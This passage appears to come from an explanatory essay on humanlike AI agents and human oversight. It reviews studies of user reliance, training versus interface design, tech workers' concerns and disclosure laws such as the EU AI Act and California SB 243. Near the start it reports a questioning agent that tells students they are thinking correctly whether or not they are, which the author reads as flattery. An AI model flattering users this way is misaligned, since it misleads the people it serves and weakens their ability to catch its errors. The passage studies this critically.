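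The interviews give some reasons for doubt. One student said the agent tells you that you are thinking correctly whether or not you are. The researchers count this as evidence that the agent avoids flattery, but it sounds more like flattery. Another student said that talking to the agent was like talking with "someone real". The agent works much like ELIZA's DOCTOR script, which left some users feeling understood. Limiting an agent to questions may keep it from giving bad advice, but there is no sign that this keeps people from attributing a mind to it.

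The idea might work better as part of an agent that also does the task. For instance, before an overseer approves a report, the agent could ask her which source supports the report's most important figure. Nobody in the pilot had a result to check, so this is untested.

### Teach users or change the interface?

Based on her theory, Macrine expects teaching to have only limited and temporary effects. She compares a chat window, where a model has a persona and uses "I", with a code completion tool that runs on the same model. She argues that users see much less of an agent in the code tool, even though they may know equally well what both are.

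Several results support her doubts about teaching. The physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors despite 20 hours of training. Puppart and Aru, whom Ibrahim and colleagues cite, had some high school students read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved math puzzles with advice that was wrong half the time, and accepted 52% of the wrong advice. The text did not significantly reduce that rate, but it made the students who read it ignore more of the right advice.

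But knowledge can help when it is specific. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In three kinds of task, the descriptions helped people catch the system's errors and rely on it more appropriately. Detailed descriptions also worked better than a general instruction in Barrett and Keil's story experiments. The video that explained how language models work had mixed results, making people warier of contradictions but no more accurate.

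In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who were more familiar with chatbots did worse on questions the chatbot got wrong, while those with stronger digital skills did better. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a company should not count on its staff learning to oversee an agent just by using it.

Macrine may be right that general lessons won't stop people from reacting to an agent as if it were a person. But a less humanlike interface would not necessarily improve oversight, because the impression of a person seems to have little effect on reliance. Some of the more promising interface changes don't involve how human the agent sounds. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while lists of sources were associated with less reliance on wrong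 ones. Sources give users something to check, while an explanation may just make the answer feel complete.

The two sides also agree more than they seem to. For example, labeling a piece of code "never run" changes the interface and also teaches the user something when she needs it.

### What workers fear and users want

Technology workers worry about the same problems. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Shelby and colleagues held seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers in late 2023. A content manager said fluent answers make errors harder to detect, because "if you're not careful you just run with it". An engineer still looked up nearly all programming errors on human forums, which he trusted more.

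Many of the workers had no clear guidance on humanlike systems, and they disagreed about what "humanlike" meant. Some meant natural conversation, while others meant humor, an apology or an apparent sense of right and wrong. One engineer doubted that anyone could write guidelines without first defining what being human means. Telling designers to make an agent less humanlike therefore gives them very little guidance. The workers gave these opinions in the first year of ChatGPT, and only four of the 30 worked on training models, so Díaz and colleagues show what worried people in the industry rather than how often such problems occur.

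In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76.2% of participants wanted a chatbot that was more humanlike than the one they had just used. The question did not mention any loss of accuracy, so the figure does not show that they would accept more errors in return. Their preference still gives companies a reason to hesitate before removing humanlike features. The study's more humanlike chatbot also led people to write more, which most companies want.

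Other measures have a commercial cost too. Warnings about flattery made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again, and Bo's participants found plain advice more helpful than any of the modified versions. A company that judged its agent by user satisfaction would probably drop these features, including any that helped users avoid mistakes.

### Rules on humanlike AI

Most rules aimed at humanlike AI rely on disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modeled their plain label on this rule.

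California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. An operator must disclose that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so it would not cover many of the agents people oversee at work.

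In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on humanlike interactive services, meaning those that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft required providers to tell users that they were talking to an AI, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and step in when users showed signs of dependence or serious distress.

These rules mainly address deception, emotional dependence and self-harm. A reminder to take a break might help with these problems even if a label does not change anyone's opinion about a policy. None of the rules is designed to help users detect an agent's errors or override it. The AI Act addresses errors and overrides separately in Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems and does not yet apply.

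Blanchard and colleagues describe two cases in which other areas of law come closer to addressing misplaced trust. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission imposed a $193,000 penalty on DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence. Users could have known that the chatbot was a machine and still trusted it too much, because the company had exaggerated its competence.
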